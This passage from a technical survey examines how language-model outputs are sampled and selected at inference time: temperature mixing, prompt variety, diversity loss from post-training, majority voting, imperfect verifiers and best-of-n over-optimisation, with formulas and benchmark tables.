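On maths and programming, the even spread usually trails only slightly, and the gap narrows as the budget grows. The gap is very large on Hi-ToM with 16 candidates, and much of it comes from using temperatures that were too low. Qwen3-8B did best on Hi-ToM at 2.5 to 3.0, but 27 of the 31 temperatures in the spread were 2.0 or lower. For Qwen3-0.6B on LiveCodeBench, some temperatures were too high. It hardly ever wrote a correct program above 1.4, but six of its 20 temperatures were higher than that.

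Wu and colleagues found that an even spread of temperatures performed similarly to each single temperature at small budgets. This result depends on the range they used, which stopped at 1.2 and so included fewer temperatures at which the models write nonsense than a higher limit would have allowed.

### When splitting the budget pays

Orly and colleagues explain the small gains with a simple case. Two questions are equally common, and each has a specialist temperature at which a candidate succeeds with probability E. A candidate sampled at the other question's specialist temperature almost never succeeds. At a compromise temperature between the two, a candidate succeeds with probability C on either question.

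If the budget is split, each question gets n/2 useful candidates and stays unsolved with probability (1 − E)^(n/2). At the compromise temperature all n candidates are useful, and the question stays unsolved with probability (1 − C)ⁿ. Splitting is better when

(1 − E)^(n/2) < (1 − C)ⁿ

Raising both sides to the power 2/n gives 1 − E < (1 − C)², which rearranges to

E > 2C − C²

On hard questions C² is negligible, so splitting helps only if each specialist temperature has more than about twice the compromise's success rate. With C = 1%, for example, E must exceed 1.99%. The rate must roughly double because splitting halves the number of useful candidates. This threshold does not depend on the budget.

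The opening example has E = 10%, so the rule gives a break-even compromise rate of about 5%. The exact rate was 5.6%, because each setting also solves the other's question 1% of the time.

Real profiles have tails like that, which makes splitting a little more attractive. If both profiles are bell curves of the same height and width, the threshold falls from 2 to √e, about 1.65. Moving half the candidates slightly left of the midpoint and half slightly right raises a question's average success rate only if its curve bends upwards at the midpoint. A bell curve bends upwards more than one standard deviation from its peak, and at one standard deviation its height is 1/√e, or about 61%, of the maximum.

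These thresholds relate directly to a question's efficient range, the temperatures at which p is at least half its best value. If the ranges of two questions overlap, splitting can hardly beat a compromise temperature. On Hi-ToM, Orly and colleagues grouped questions of similar hardness and found that each group had a temperature that was efficient for at least 83% of its questions. The ranges overlapped less for the hardest questions on MATH-500, where the best shared temperature was efficient for only a third to two thirds of a group, depending on the model. Mixing could help most on those questions, but the benchmark has few of them.

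Orly and colleagues add that splitting when you shouldn't loses much more than failing to split when you should. Their formula doesn't establish this, so the claim is less sound than the doubling rule. With 100 candidates and C fixed at 1%, needless splitting loses 24 points when E is also 1%, while not splitting loses 15 points when E is 3%. But with E fixed at 2%, needless splitting loses 14 points when C is 1.5%, while not splitting loses 24 points when C is 0.5%.

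### Which questions decide the outcome

The doubling rule explains why a mix gains little on questions of similar difficulty. But easy and hard questions often have quite different best temperatures, so a mix might still help by covering both. Orly and colleagues' other explanation for the small gain is that, at any given budget, most of those easy and hard questions don't affect the comparison.

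As with the choice of a single temperature, the questions that count are those whose hardness H is close to n. One more candidate raises a question's coverage by about

(1/H) · e^(−n/H)

For a fixed n, the gain from an extra candidate is largest when H = n. With 100 candidates, the gain on a question of hardness 10 is 0.1% of the gain at hardness 100. It is about a quarter of that gain at hardness 1,000 and under 3% at hardness 10,000.

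Gains exceed 37% (1/e) of the maximum only for questions within a range of hardness whose upper limit is about 20 times its lower limit, here roughly 30 to 630. Questions in such a range usually share good temperatures, so one temperature tuned to the budget captures most of the gain a mix could offer.

The argument is less secure at very large budgets. Orly and colleagues' profiles leave out questions with a best success rate below 0.1%, or a hardness above 1,000. For the 12,289 candidates in the mixes of Wu and colleagues, the band that matters runs from a hardness of about 4,000 to 77,000, which is outside the measured range. Efficient ranges get narrower as questions get harder, so the two extra AIME problems may be a real effect of mixing at a scale that Orly and colleagues didn't study.

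### Mixes that also vary the model

The largest published gains from mixing come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of OSCA, which varied other settings as well as temperature. On LiveCodeBench, OSCA could choose among GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek models, temperatures from 0 to 1.6, and Python or C++. On LiveBench, a set of questions on maths, reasoning, language and data analysis, it could choose among three open models of about 70 billion parameters and temperatures from 0 to 1.8. The table shows coverage on test questions that were not used to choose the mix.

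| Benchmark | n | Best single setting | Even spread | OSCA's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 48.9% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| | 8 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 75.4% |
| | 128 | 66.0% | 85.6% | 86.1% |
| LiveBench | 2 | 48.4% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| | 8 | 65.2% | 59.0% | 67.0% |
| | 128 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

On LiveCodeBench, four candidates from OSCA's mix covered 72.0% of the problems, while 512 candidates from the best single setting covered 70.2%. The single setting was at a disadvantage, however, because Zhang and colleagues chose it by its training coverage with 50 candidates and used it for every number of candidates.

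An experiment on LiveBench separated the effect of temperature from that of the model. When OSCA could mix temperatures but use only one model, its coverage fell to that of the best single setting. When it could mix models but had to use the same temperature for all of them, it did worse than that setting. Temperature mattered, since different models may well need different values, but mixing temperatures within one model was no better than choosing one good temperature. This agrees with Orly and colleagues' results, even though the two teams used different models and benchmarks.

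*Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same work, added a set of hard programming tasks and again mixed models as well as temperatures. No version repeats the temperature-only test on programming problems, where the gains were largest.

Learning a mix also takes data. On LiveCodeBench with 256 or 512 candidates, OSCA's mix did slightly worse than the even spread. Fifty training candidates per setting often include no correct answer to a question with a 1% success rate, yet such questions matter most when there are this many candidates. Zhang and colleagues likewise found on LiveBench that smaller training sets hurt results most above 64 candidates.

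### Choosing a temperature for each question

A mix would be unnecessary if software could predict the best setting for each question. Zhang and colleagues tried this on LiveCodeBench by finding the training problems most similar to each new problem and dividing the candidates according to the settings that had worked best on those. This method scored below OSCA, which uses one mix for all problems, at every number of candidates they reported. The gap was at least 3.2 points with two candidates and as little as 0.1 with 128. Similar wording seems to be a poor guide to which setting a problem needs.

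A trained predictor may do better. Chloe H. (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on that chooses a sampling strategy, such as greedy decoding, top-k or min-p, based on the question and the budget. It improved results by 2–3% at a fixed number of parallel candidates, a modest gain for a method that needs training on problems with checkable answers.

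### Who gains from mixing

Anyone who has a few hundred questions with known answers can find a good single temperature for the intended budget, and the evidence gives little reason to mix temperatures after that. The case for mixing is strongest when people cannot tune because the kind of task is new, they have no answer key, or the model is unfamiliar.

Spreading n candidates evenly over m temperatures gives each question n/m candidates at whichever of those temperatures suits it best, and the other candidates cannot lower coverage. With 120 candidates over 12 temperatures, every question has at least the coverage that ten candidates at the best of those temperatures would give. A badly chosen single temperature has no such guarantee. With 16 candidates, Qwen3-8B covered 67.4% of programming problems at T = 0.1 and 49.4% at T = 3.0, compared with 76.4% for the even spread and 79.9% for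 the best single temperature.

A sensible guess at a single temperature can still beat a spread that is too wide. In Orly and colleagues' results, T = 0.8 alone covered more LiveCodeBench problems than the even spread did for all four models at every budget from 2 to 512. But 0.8 would be far from the best choice for Qwen3-8B on Hi-ToM. A mix should therefore leave out temperatures at which the model's answers become incoherent, which a few test outputs will show, and very low ones, where the candidates mostly repeat each other. The range that Wu and colleagues kept, 0.4 to 1.2, is a reasonable starting point for models like theirs.

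This analysis concerns coverage and assumes a verifier that always recognises a correct candidate. The guarantee does not hold for a majority vote, because candidates from a badly chosen temperature add wrong votes.

With a reliable verifier, a user can also wait to change the temperature until it becomes necessary. Jeong's test supports this because each failure at one temperature makes it more likely that the temperature works badly for that question. After several hundred failures at T = 0.7, switching the remaining candidates to other temperatures takes no extra compute, and Wu and colleagues' control suggests that it may occasionally solve a problem that thousands more candidates at 0.7 would not.

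## Other ways to make candidates differ

Mixing temperatures usually gains little over using one good temperature, because the questions that matter at a given budget tend to do well at the same temperatures. But software can also vary the instructions, the model's assigned role, the worked examples in the prompt, or the model itself between runs.

### Why temperature changes wording more than approach

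Temperature doesn't change the model's ranking of the next tokens, but a different prompt does. A method the model would almost never use on its own can become its most likely one if the prompt suggests it.

Most tokens in an answer affect only its wording, but a few decide the approach. Suppose a model starts a maths solution with algebra 99.9% of the time and by counting cases 0.1% of the time. With 16 candidates at T = 1, the chance that at least one counts cases is 1.6%. At T = 1.5 the chance rises to 15%, but wrong tokens also become more likely at every later step. If the solution has 100 positions where the right token has a 99.9% probability at T = 1, the model picks the right token at all of them 90% of the time at T = 1 and 37% of the time at T = 1.5. A prompt that suggests counting cases could get most candidates to use that method without raising the temperature.

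One way around the problem is to raise the temperature only while the model plans. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) introduces a method of the same name, in which the model writes a short statement of what it intends to do and then an answer that follows it. Using a higher temperature for the plan than for the answer gave better answers at the same level of variety in one test, but made no difference on another benchmark.

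Raising the temperature for the whole text does little to make the ideas more varied. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o produced 990 ideas at each temperature. The ideas fell into 22 categories at T = 1 and 23 at T = 1.5, and at T = 2 the text was often garbled.

Two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, do not let users change the temperature when the models reason before answering (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, *Gacha Decoding*, 2026), so users have to vary something else.

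### Different prompts for the same question

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of varied prompts on tasks with right answers, in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. They had GPT-4o-mini write 100 programs for each task in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and added different kinds of text to the prompt, including roles such as "mentor" or "innovator" and instructions that gave problem-solving advice.

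| Added to the prompt | Coverage at n = 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.1% |
| Irrelevant nonsense verse | 81.6% |
| Roles | 82.6% |
| Instructions | 89.9% |

Every row has the same budget, so extra compute cannot explain the gain from instructions. Roles added only half a point.

The team also asked models for ideas on how to solve each question, then added a different idea to the prompt for each run. GPT-4o-mini always wrote the solutions, while the ideas came from GPT-4o-mini, the older GPT-3.5, or a pool of four models.

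| Benchmark | No ideas | Own ideas | GPT-3.5's ideas | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval | 90.9% | 93.3% | 94.5% | 95.1% |

These are also coverage figures for 100 candidates. The largest gain, on MMLU-Pro, is the least convincing because the test is multiple choice with up to ten options, so 100 varied guesses could include the right one without better reasoning. Lucky guesses are unlikely on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, where the four-model pool solved seven more problems than the plain prompt.

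Wang, Chen and colleagues then varied how closely the added text related to the question. Adding baking ideas to a maths problem did not help, nor did repeating the question word for word. Ideas about the question itself helped most, followed by rewordings of it. In a separate test on HumanEval, a higher temperature generally improved coverage with the plain prompt, and varied prompts improved it further at each temperature.

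A short calculation shows why variety can help. Suppose one candidate fails on a question with probability f₁ under the first prompt and f₂ under the second. If each prompt gets half the candidates, all n fail with probability

f₁^(n/2) · f₂^(n/2) = √(f₁ⁿ · f₂ⁿ) ≤ (f₁ⁿ + f₂ⁿ) / 2

The right-hand side is the average of the failure rates from using each prompt alone. The mix therefore never does worse than that average, and it does better whenever the prompts differ on a question. If two such prompts have the same coverage over the whole benchmark, the mix beats both. If one is much weaker, the mix may not beat the better prompt.

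The inequality also holds for temperatures, but two prompts are more likely than two temperatures to be equally good overall while succeeding on different questions. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove a more general version, which requires that the added text change the success rate and that no single addition make the results much worse than they are with the plain prompt.

### Variety in open-ended tasks

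Stories, arguments and advice have no single correct answer, so experiments on them measure how varied and how good the outputs are. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) sorts methods by what changes between runs. With temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, the prompt stays the same and the outputs differ only by chance. Other methods add a meaningless random string. The paper's own method gives each run a short outline specifying tone, perspective and focus. On five tasks with four models, it produced more varied outputs than the other methods, at comparable quality.

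An outline helps only if the model follows it. They therefore use entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier for tokens, to measure what fraction of the variety in the outlines reaches the finished text. They take the entropy of the outputs overall, subtract their entropy when the outline is fixed, and divide by the entropy of the outlines. A result of 0 means the model ignored the outlines, and 1 means a reader could recover each outline from its text.

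Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) enforce the choice more strictly in *STATe-of-Thoughts*. For each run, a controller picks an action from a fixed list, such as a personality trait to express or an age group to address. The software then writes matching opening words for the model's reasoning, and the model has to continue from them. They drew eight answers to each creative prompt in NoveltyBench, a benchmark of response variety, and counted how many were really different. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

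| Method | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.68 | 1.98 | 2.41 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.31 | 2.59 | 3.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, actions listed in the prompt | 2.98 | 3.33 | 3.76 |
| Action templates | 4.24 | 4.57 | 4.94 |

Doubling the temperature added about 0.7 distinct answers for both the plain prompt and the templates. The templates gave about 2.5 more distinct answers than the plain prompt at every temperature, and more at T = 0.5 than any other method gave at T = 1. They also scored higher on quality, with 3.73 against 3.23 for the next best method at T = 1. Listing the actions without forcing the openings (third row) gave only part of the gain.

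In Geng and colleagues' method, the model lists the decisions that will shape its answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. For each decision, the model writes several options and a random number generator picks one. The model takes that choice into account when it lists options for the next decision. Because the randomness comes from outside the model, the candidates differ even with greedy decoding.

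With Claude Opus 4.8 and 256 answers per prompt, this method gave 7.1 times the variety of ordinary sampling on everyday chat requests, counting only answers of similar quality. About 55 of its answers were as varied as 256 from the next best method, which asked for a list of different responses. Each answer takes more tokens because the model has to write out the options first.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared parallel sampling with asking for all n candidates in one pass, and with asking for them one at a time while showing the model its earlier ones. At matched budgets, both alternatives gave more variety at comparable quality, but they lose some of the speed of parallel sampling because the candidates are no longer generated independently. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) keeps the runs separate and just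 tells the model to stand out from other answers to the same task. This increased variety for all three models tested and used about 10% more tokens.

None of these experiments shows that coverage rises on maths or code, where most unusual answers are wrong.

### Examples combined with a higher temperature

*Stable LLM Ensemble* (Niimi, 2025) varied both the worked example in the prompt and the temperature. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the star ratings, from 1 to 5, of 1,000 restaurant reviews. Each of five runs used a different example review, and the final prediction was the median of the five. Niimi either picked the examples at random or grouped 18,000 reviews into five clusters by meaning and took the most central review from each.

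The table shows the average F1 score over the five ratings. For each rating, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that rating that are right with the share of reviews with that rating that the model finds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Examples | T | Average single run | Median of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.596 |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.591 |
| Representative | 0.8 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
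| Representative | 1.5 | 0.485 | 0.636 |

Raising the temperature lifted the median's score from 0.557 to 0.636 with representative examples but had no effect with random ones. Single runs got worse in both cases, so the gain came entirely from combining runs. One of the five runs with representative examples scored only 0.193 at T = 1.5, but taking the median limited the effect of its errors.

The evidence is thin. Niimi tested only one five-example set of each kind, and at T = 0.8 the random set did better than the representative one. The best combination scored 0.040 higher than that random set, about half of the 0.079 gain suggested by the temperature change. Each answer was also a single token, so a high temperature could not disrupt a chain of reasoning.

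### Different models

Mixing models produced much of the gain in the OSCA experiments on dividing a budget, but only when each model could have its own temperature. Simply adding a second model is less reliable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measures how much of the range of good answers a set of outputs covers. On one set of open-ended prompts, the best single model scored 47.0%, and splitting the budget between the best two scored 45.6%. Picking the best model for each prompt with hindsight scored 59.6%, which is an upper limit for software that has to predict the best model in advance.

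Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared rewording yes-or-no questions for one model with asking several models, taking a majority vote in both cases. Rewording consistently gave better accuracy. The groups of models usually scored between their best and worst members, so a user who knew the best member would have done better with that one alone.

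### Roles in place of mixed temperatures: GRACE

*GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for answering questions about data tables. Up to four agents write and run Python code for the same question. The first agent gets the plain prompt, and each of the others gets one of four roles that push it towards a different way of making decisions. Language-model judges choose a result or reject them all. If they reject them all, the roles rotate and the agents try again with criticism of their work. All agents share one temperature, 0.65 on the first attempt and 1.0 on retries.

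A single run of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 39.0% of 246 data-analysis questions correctly. Four agents without retries reached 61.8%, and one agent with up to four retries reached 66.7%. Two agents with up to four retries did best, at 70.7%.

Picariello and colleagues say that they did not isolate the effects of roles, rotation or temperature, and that the single run used less compute than the full system. Their results suggest that roles were not the main cause. The lone agent starts without a role but still came within four points of the best result, probably because it could use the criticism to see what to fix. GRACE therefore shows that a system that relies on roles for variety can work, but it does not show that roles work better than mixed temperatures.

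### How training narrows a model's answers

Sampling varied answers is hard partly because post-training removes variety. A base model has learned only to continue text. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it to prefer answers that people or other models rate higher, and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, always at T = 0.6, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

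| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety when it learned from answers from just two other models. On story prompts, its vocabulary became more varied than the base model's, but its stories became more alike. Turning off the reasoning step lowered accuracy on hard tasks and restored almost no variety, which suggests that the loss of variety is in the model's weights.

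Some of the loss in diversity is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives more similar answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on short Python tasks and 83% on tasks that test whether a model follows instructions.

Coverage falls if training makes rare correct answers rarer. In the earlier benchmark, candidates solve half the questions 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and cuts the second to 0.1%, a single candidate's accuracy rises from 25.5% to 45%, but coverage with 100 candidates falls from 82% to 55%.

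*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern. During training, single-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 candidates fell. The base model overtook the trained one as n grew. Training with 32 attempts per question instead of 8 helped slightly, plausibly because a solution the model never finds during training earns no reward.

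Some other models do not show the reversal, at least at the budgets tested. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), reinforcement learning improved coverage at every budget from 8 to 128 candidates. The improvement on a set of competition maths problems shrank from 8.3% to 1.2% over that range, but on one set of programming problems it was still 5% at 128. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the coverage curves of the base and trained models crossed on competition maths for models with 7 billion parameters but not for those with 32 billion. On logic puzzles, training raised coverage at both sizes. So a trained model is usually the better choice for tens of candidates, but for hundreds it is worth testing the base model too.

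### Putting variety back

Karouzos and colleagues compared sampling with and without reasoning and conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot fix the narrowing by themselves. Geng and colleagues supplied randomness from outside the model and found that variety under their method grew as models became more capable, even while ordinary sampling became more uniform. This result limits the first team's conclusion.

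Developers can also change how the model is trained. Proposed methods add paraphrased examples to the training data, reward varied sets of answers, or limit how far reinforcement learning can concentrate the model's probabilities. These methods require another round of training, which is expensive.

*Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka, 2026) combines the weights of a model from before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to people's preferences. Language models process text through a stack of layers, and the merged model takes its first i layers from the aligned version and the rest from the unaligned base version. The user chooses i. The reasoning is that early layers deal more with words and later ones with meaning, so using the base model's later layers should bring back its range of content.

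They tested every value of i on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task. Almost all the merged models produced outputs that varied more in meaning than the aligned model's. On translation and summarisation, where they also measured quality, merging gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity in most cases than sampling at temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, quality stayed fairly steady up to T = 1 and then dropped sharply. Reversing the order, with the base model's layers first, gave less varied wording at most values of i, which fits the team's reasoning about early layers.

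The Qwen results are harder to interpret because the team gave every model plain text without the chat format that aligned models expect, and the aligned Qwen did worse than its base version. Sumita and colleagues also warn that merged models may lose some of the safety behaviour learned through alignment. The method needs the weights of both versions, which rules out most commercial models, and nobody has yet tested whether it raises coverage on maths or code.

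### When varied prompts make things worse

The clearest negative result comes from AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve olympiad-level maths problems. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave the runs different reasoning strategies to try to stop them making the same mistakes, then took a majority vote. No change of this kind beat the baseline in more than 23 experiments with three models on 50 problems.

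The varied prompts made errors less alike, but they also made each candidate less accurate, and the second effect was larger. Nitarach's most informative test used eight runs at T = 0.5, two for each of four strategies. Runs repeat each other more at that temperature, so varied prompts were most likely to help there, but they still did not make up for the lost accuracy. Changing the prompts moved the score by at most about two points, whereas switching from a 20-billion-parameter model to a 120-billion-parameter one from the same family raised it from 31.0 to 39.3.

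The same trade-off exists for coverage. Suppose the usual prompt solves a question 10% of the time and an alternative solves it 5% of the time. Ten candidates from the usual prompt give 65% coverage, while five from each give 54%. Mixing in the alternative raises overall coverage only if it gains more on other questions than it loses on questions like this one.

The conflict with Wang, Chen and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because their gains were in coverage. When they took a majority vote on maths problems, varied prompts gave no consistent improvement. They found gains when a language model judged the answers, but on maths they counted a question as solved if any of the ten highest-rated answers was right, a much looser test than having to return one answer.

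Varied prompts are therefore most promising when there is a reliable verifier and every prompt works well alone. Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend testing whether a prompt lowers answer quality before adding it to the mix.

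## Choosing one candidate by vote or by score

Voting and scoring usually beat a single candidate, but each reaches a level that further candidates cannot raise.

### Why a vote settles on the most common answer

As the number of candidates grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually wins, whether or not it is right.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and each of 30 other wrong answers 1% of the time.

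| n | Coverage | Vote returns the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A vote over ten candidates does slightly better than a single candidate because it filters out the scattered answers. Beyond ten, adding candidates mostly makes the answer sampled 40% of the time more certain to win.

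How fast this happens depends on the gap between the two leading answers. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the expected lead grows in proportion to n and its random variation in proportion to √n. The two are equal when

n = (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² − 1

That is 69 candidates in this example, but only about 2 if the leading answers have probabilities of 60% and 10%.

As candidates are added, the accuracy of the vote across a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick prove this and call the limit the modal ceiling. In their logs of 256 answers per competition maths problem, the vote's accuracy had nearly reached its final 45% by about 64 candidates, while coverage kept rising.

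The correct answer can win with less than half the votes. In the same logs, more than half the candidates were correct on only 20% of the problems. Voting chose the correct answer on another 25% because the wrong answers were so scattered that the correct one still had the most votes.

The gap between voting and coverage is smaller on easier questions. With 10,000 candidates per school maths problem, both Llama 3 models that Brown and colleagues tested reached 100% coverage. The vote was right on 87% of problems for the 8-billion-parameter model and 97% for the 70-billion one, compared with 77% and 93% for single candidates.

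### A different limit, on benchmark scores

Bay and Yearick's calculation that 10,000 candidates per question measure a model's average accuracy no better than about two independent ones rests on a formula for the effective number of samples. It is easy to misread as a limit on voting:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two candidates for the same question, measured across a benchmark, and n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

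The formula for n_eff limits only how precisely average accuracy can be estimated. A vote is taken on one question at a time, and the candidates are independent given the question. In the logs with 256 candidates per question, ρ was about 0.4, which caps n_eff at 2.5, but the vote kept improving up to about 64 candidates.

For voting, Bay and Yearick suggest a sample budget on the order of the number of effectively different answers. That number had a median of about 13 in those logs, so sampling by their rule would have stopped somewhat early.

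### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose one candidate in 20 is correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 candidates, on average 50 are correct and 45 of those pass, while 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones also pass. A randomly chosen accepted candidate is therefore correct about 49% of the time. Drawing more candidates doesn't change either of the verifier's acceptance rates.

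Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, t the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Any given candidate passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and

selected accuracy = (tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and only this factor grows with n.

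| n | Coverage | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 49% |

Cutting the verifier's false acceptances from 5% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 49% to 83%. Accepting every correct candidate instead of 90% of them would raise it only to 51%. The software can draw another candidate if the verifier rejects a correct one, but the user may receive a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts.

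The ceiling also depends on the question. With the same verifier, an accepted candidate is right 95% of the time on a question with p = 0.5, but only 15% of the time when p = 0.01. Easy questions usually produce an accepted candidate within a few tries, so the later tries go mostly to hard questions, where an accepted candidate is probably wrong.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of an imperfect verifier on two sets of short Python tasks. The original unit tests acted as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct. Programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set more often when they came from weaker models. Some models would have stayed below the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited tries.

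A second experiment gave 1 point for a correct program and subtracted between 0 and 8 points for a faulty one that passed the original tests. If no program passed, the score was 0. The best number of tries was often below 10, even though there was no penalty for extra tries. When the penalty for a faulty program was high enough, a weak model did best by not trying at all. Most of the difference between strong and weak models came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would reduce it.

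Iyengar adds that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass the tests, probably because their errors are subtler. This is consistent with the earlier finding because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, so a larger share of its passing programs can still be correct.

Checking each candidate several times does not always help either. Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, and a language model judge accepts each of these on 90% of calls. Another 8% are wrong but persuasive, and the judge accepts each of these on 80% of calls. It always rejects the rest. With one call per candidate, 74% of the accepted candidates are correct. A majority vote over many calls accepts all the correct candidates but also all the persuasive wrong ones, so the share drops to 71%.

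Iyengar proves that repeated checks lower the ceiling whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Real judges met this condition on competition maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges. They did not meet it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

In Iyengar's tests, every fixed rule for dividing compute between generating and checking answers scored at least 2.5 points below the best division in some setting. Using the formula with error rates estimated from a small set of labelled examples came within 0.8 points of the best division every time.

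### Why a learned score can get worse as n grows

Many verifiers score each candidate instead of accepting or rejecting it, and best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest score. As n grows, the winner's score gets higher, so the result depends increasingly on which kind of candidate reaches the very top scores.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, work out where this leads. Let c be how many times as likely a correct candidate is as a wrong one to exceed a very high score. Under mild conditions, the chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer approaches

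cp / (1 + (c − 1)p)

If p = 0.3 and c = 4, the limit is 63%. If c = 1, the score carries no information at the top and the limit is 30%, the same as for a random candidate. If c = 0.5, the limit is 18%, which is worse than a random candidate. A score can be useful in its middle range but misleading at the top, in which case a small n helps and a large n does harm. This effect is called reward over-optimisation.

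Larger samples are also more likely to include a rare answer that exploits a flaw in the scorer. If one candidate in 1,000 does so, ten candidates include such an answer about 1% of the time and 1,000 include one 63% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound on how far best-of-n can move from the model's ordinary behaviour. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 at n = 8 and 4.5 at n = 256.

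Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, measured over-optimisation on 1,319 school maths questions. They stored 512 answers per question from each of three small models and scored them with two reward models, which are trained to predict how good people would find an answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from returning the highest-scoring of 256 candidates instead of a single candidate.

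| Model that wrote the answers | Scored by OASST-RM-2.1 | Scored by Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the OASST scorer, the average score of the returned answer kept rising with n for all three models, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The score alone is therefore not enough to choose n. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was highest with a single candidate.

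### Choosing n from past answers

Someone with an answer key could choose n by testing several values. Schweisthal and colleagues developed a method for people who have only a log of past questions, with one answer to each and a record of whether it was good. The method needs more samples from the model but not its probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Best-of-n favours an answer only according to its rank by score. If a logged answer scores higher than a share F of fresh candidates, best-of-n returns it about n·Fⁿ⁻¹ times as often as ordinary sampling does, provided ties are rare. At n = 8, this factor is 7.5 for an answer that beats 99% of the others and 0.06 for one that beats half of them.

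The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw several hundred new candidates for each logged question and score them.
2. Use their scores to find the weight of each logged answer at a given n.
3. Predict how good the best-of-n answers would be from a separate model of the outcome, then correct the prediction with the weighted errors it makes on the logged answers.
4. Repeat for n = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 with the same candidates, and compute a cautious lower estimate of the gain over one candidate.
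5. Use the n with the highest lower estimate, or one candidate if no lower estimate is above zero.

The fifth step is meant to prevent harm. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the chosen budget is at least as good as using one candidate about 95% of the time. They tested the method 100 times with 3,973 logged questions. For Qwen3.5-4B with the OASST scorer, where any extra candidates do harm, picking the n with the highest estimated value lowered accuracy in 73% of the tests, and the average drop over all tests was 0.8 points. The cautious rule lowered accuracy in 14% of the tests, and the average drop over all tests was 0.2 points.

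That 14% exceeds the promised 5% because the estimates become unreliable at large n. At n = 256, only logged answers near the top of the ranking have much weight, so the 3,973 questions carry about as much information as 25 questions would. Allowing budgets up to 512 raised the share of harmful choices to 33%.

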